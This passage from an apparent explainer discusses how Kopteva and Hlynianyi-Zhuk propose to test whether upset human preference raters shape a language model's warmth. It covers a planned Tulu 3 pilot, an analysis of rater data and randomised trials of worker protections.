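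This can separate general warmth from warmth that appears mainly when users are upset, but it can't show where the pattern came from. The planned pilot study has an even less direct connection to human raters. It compares three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model whose training used newly generated comparisons with preference ratings from GPT-4o. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a test of whether the measurements work, not of whether raters' states affected the model.

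Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires data that companies don't publish. With timestamps and rater IDs, a company could calculate how much of each rater's recent work was upsetting and check whether their preferences shifted afterwards. It would have to control for prompt topic, model version and any guideline changes. If preferences stayed stable after these adjustments, that would count against the hypothesis.

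Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest that psychological support, fair pay and limits on upsetting material could make labels more reliable as well as protect workers. A company could test the limits by introducing them for randomly chosen teams first and comparing those teams' labels with other teams' labels on the same items. The test would need many teams, not just many raters, because members of a team share a schedule and a workload.
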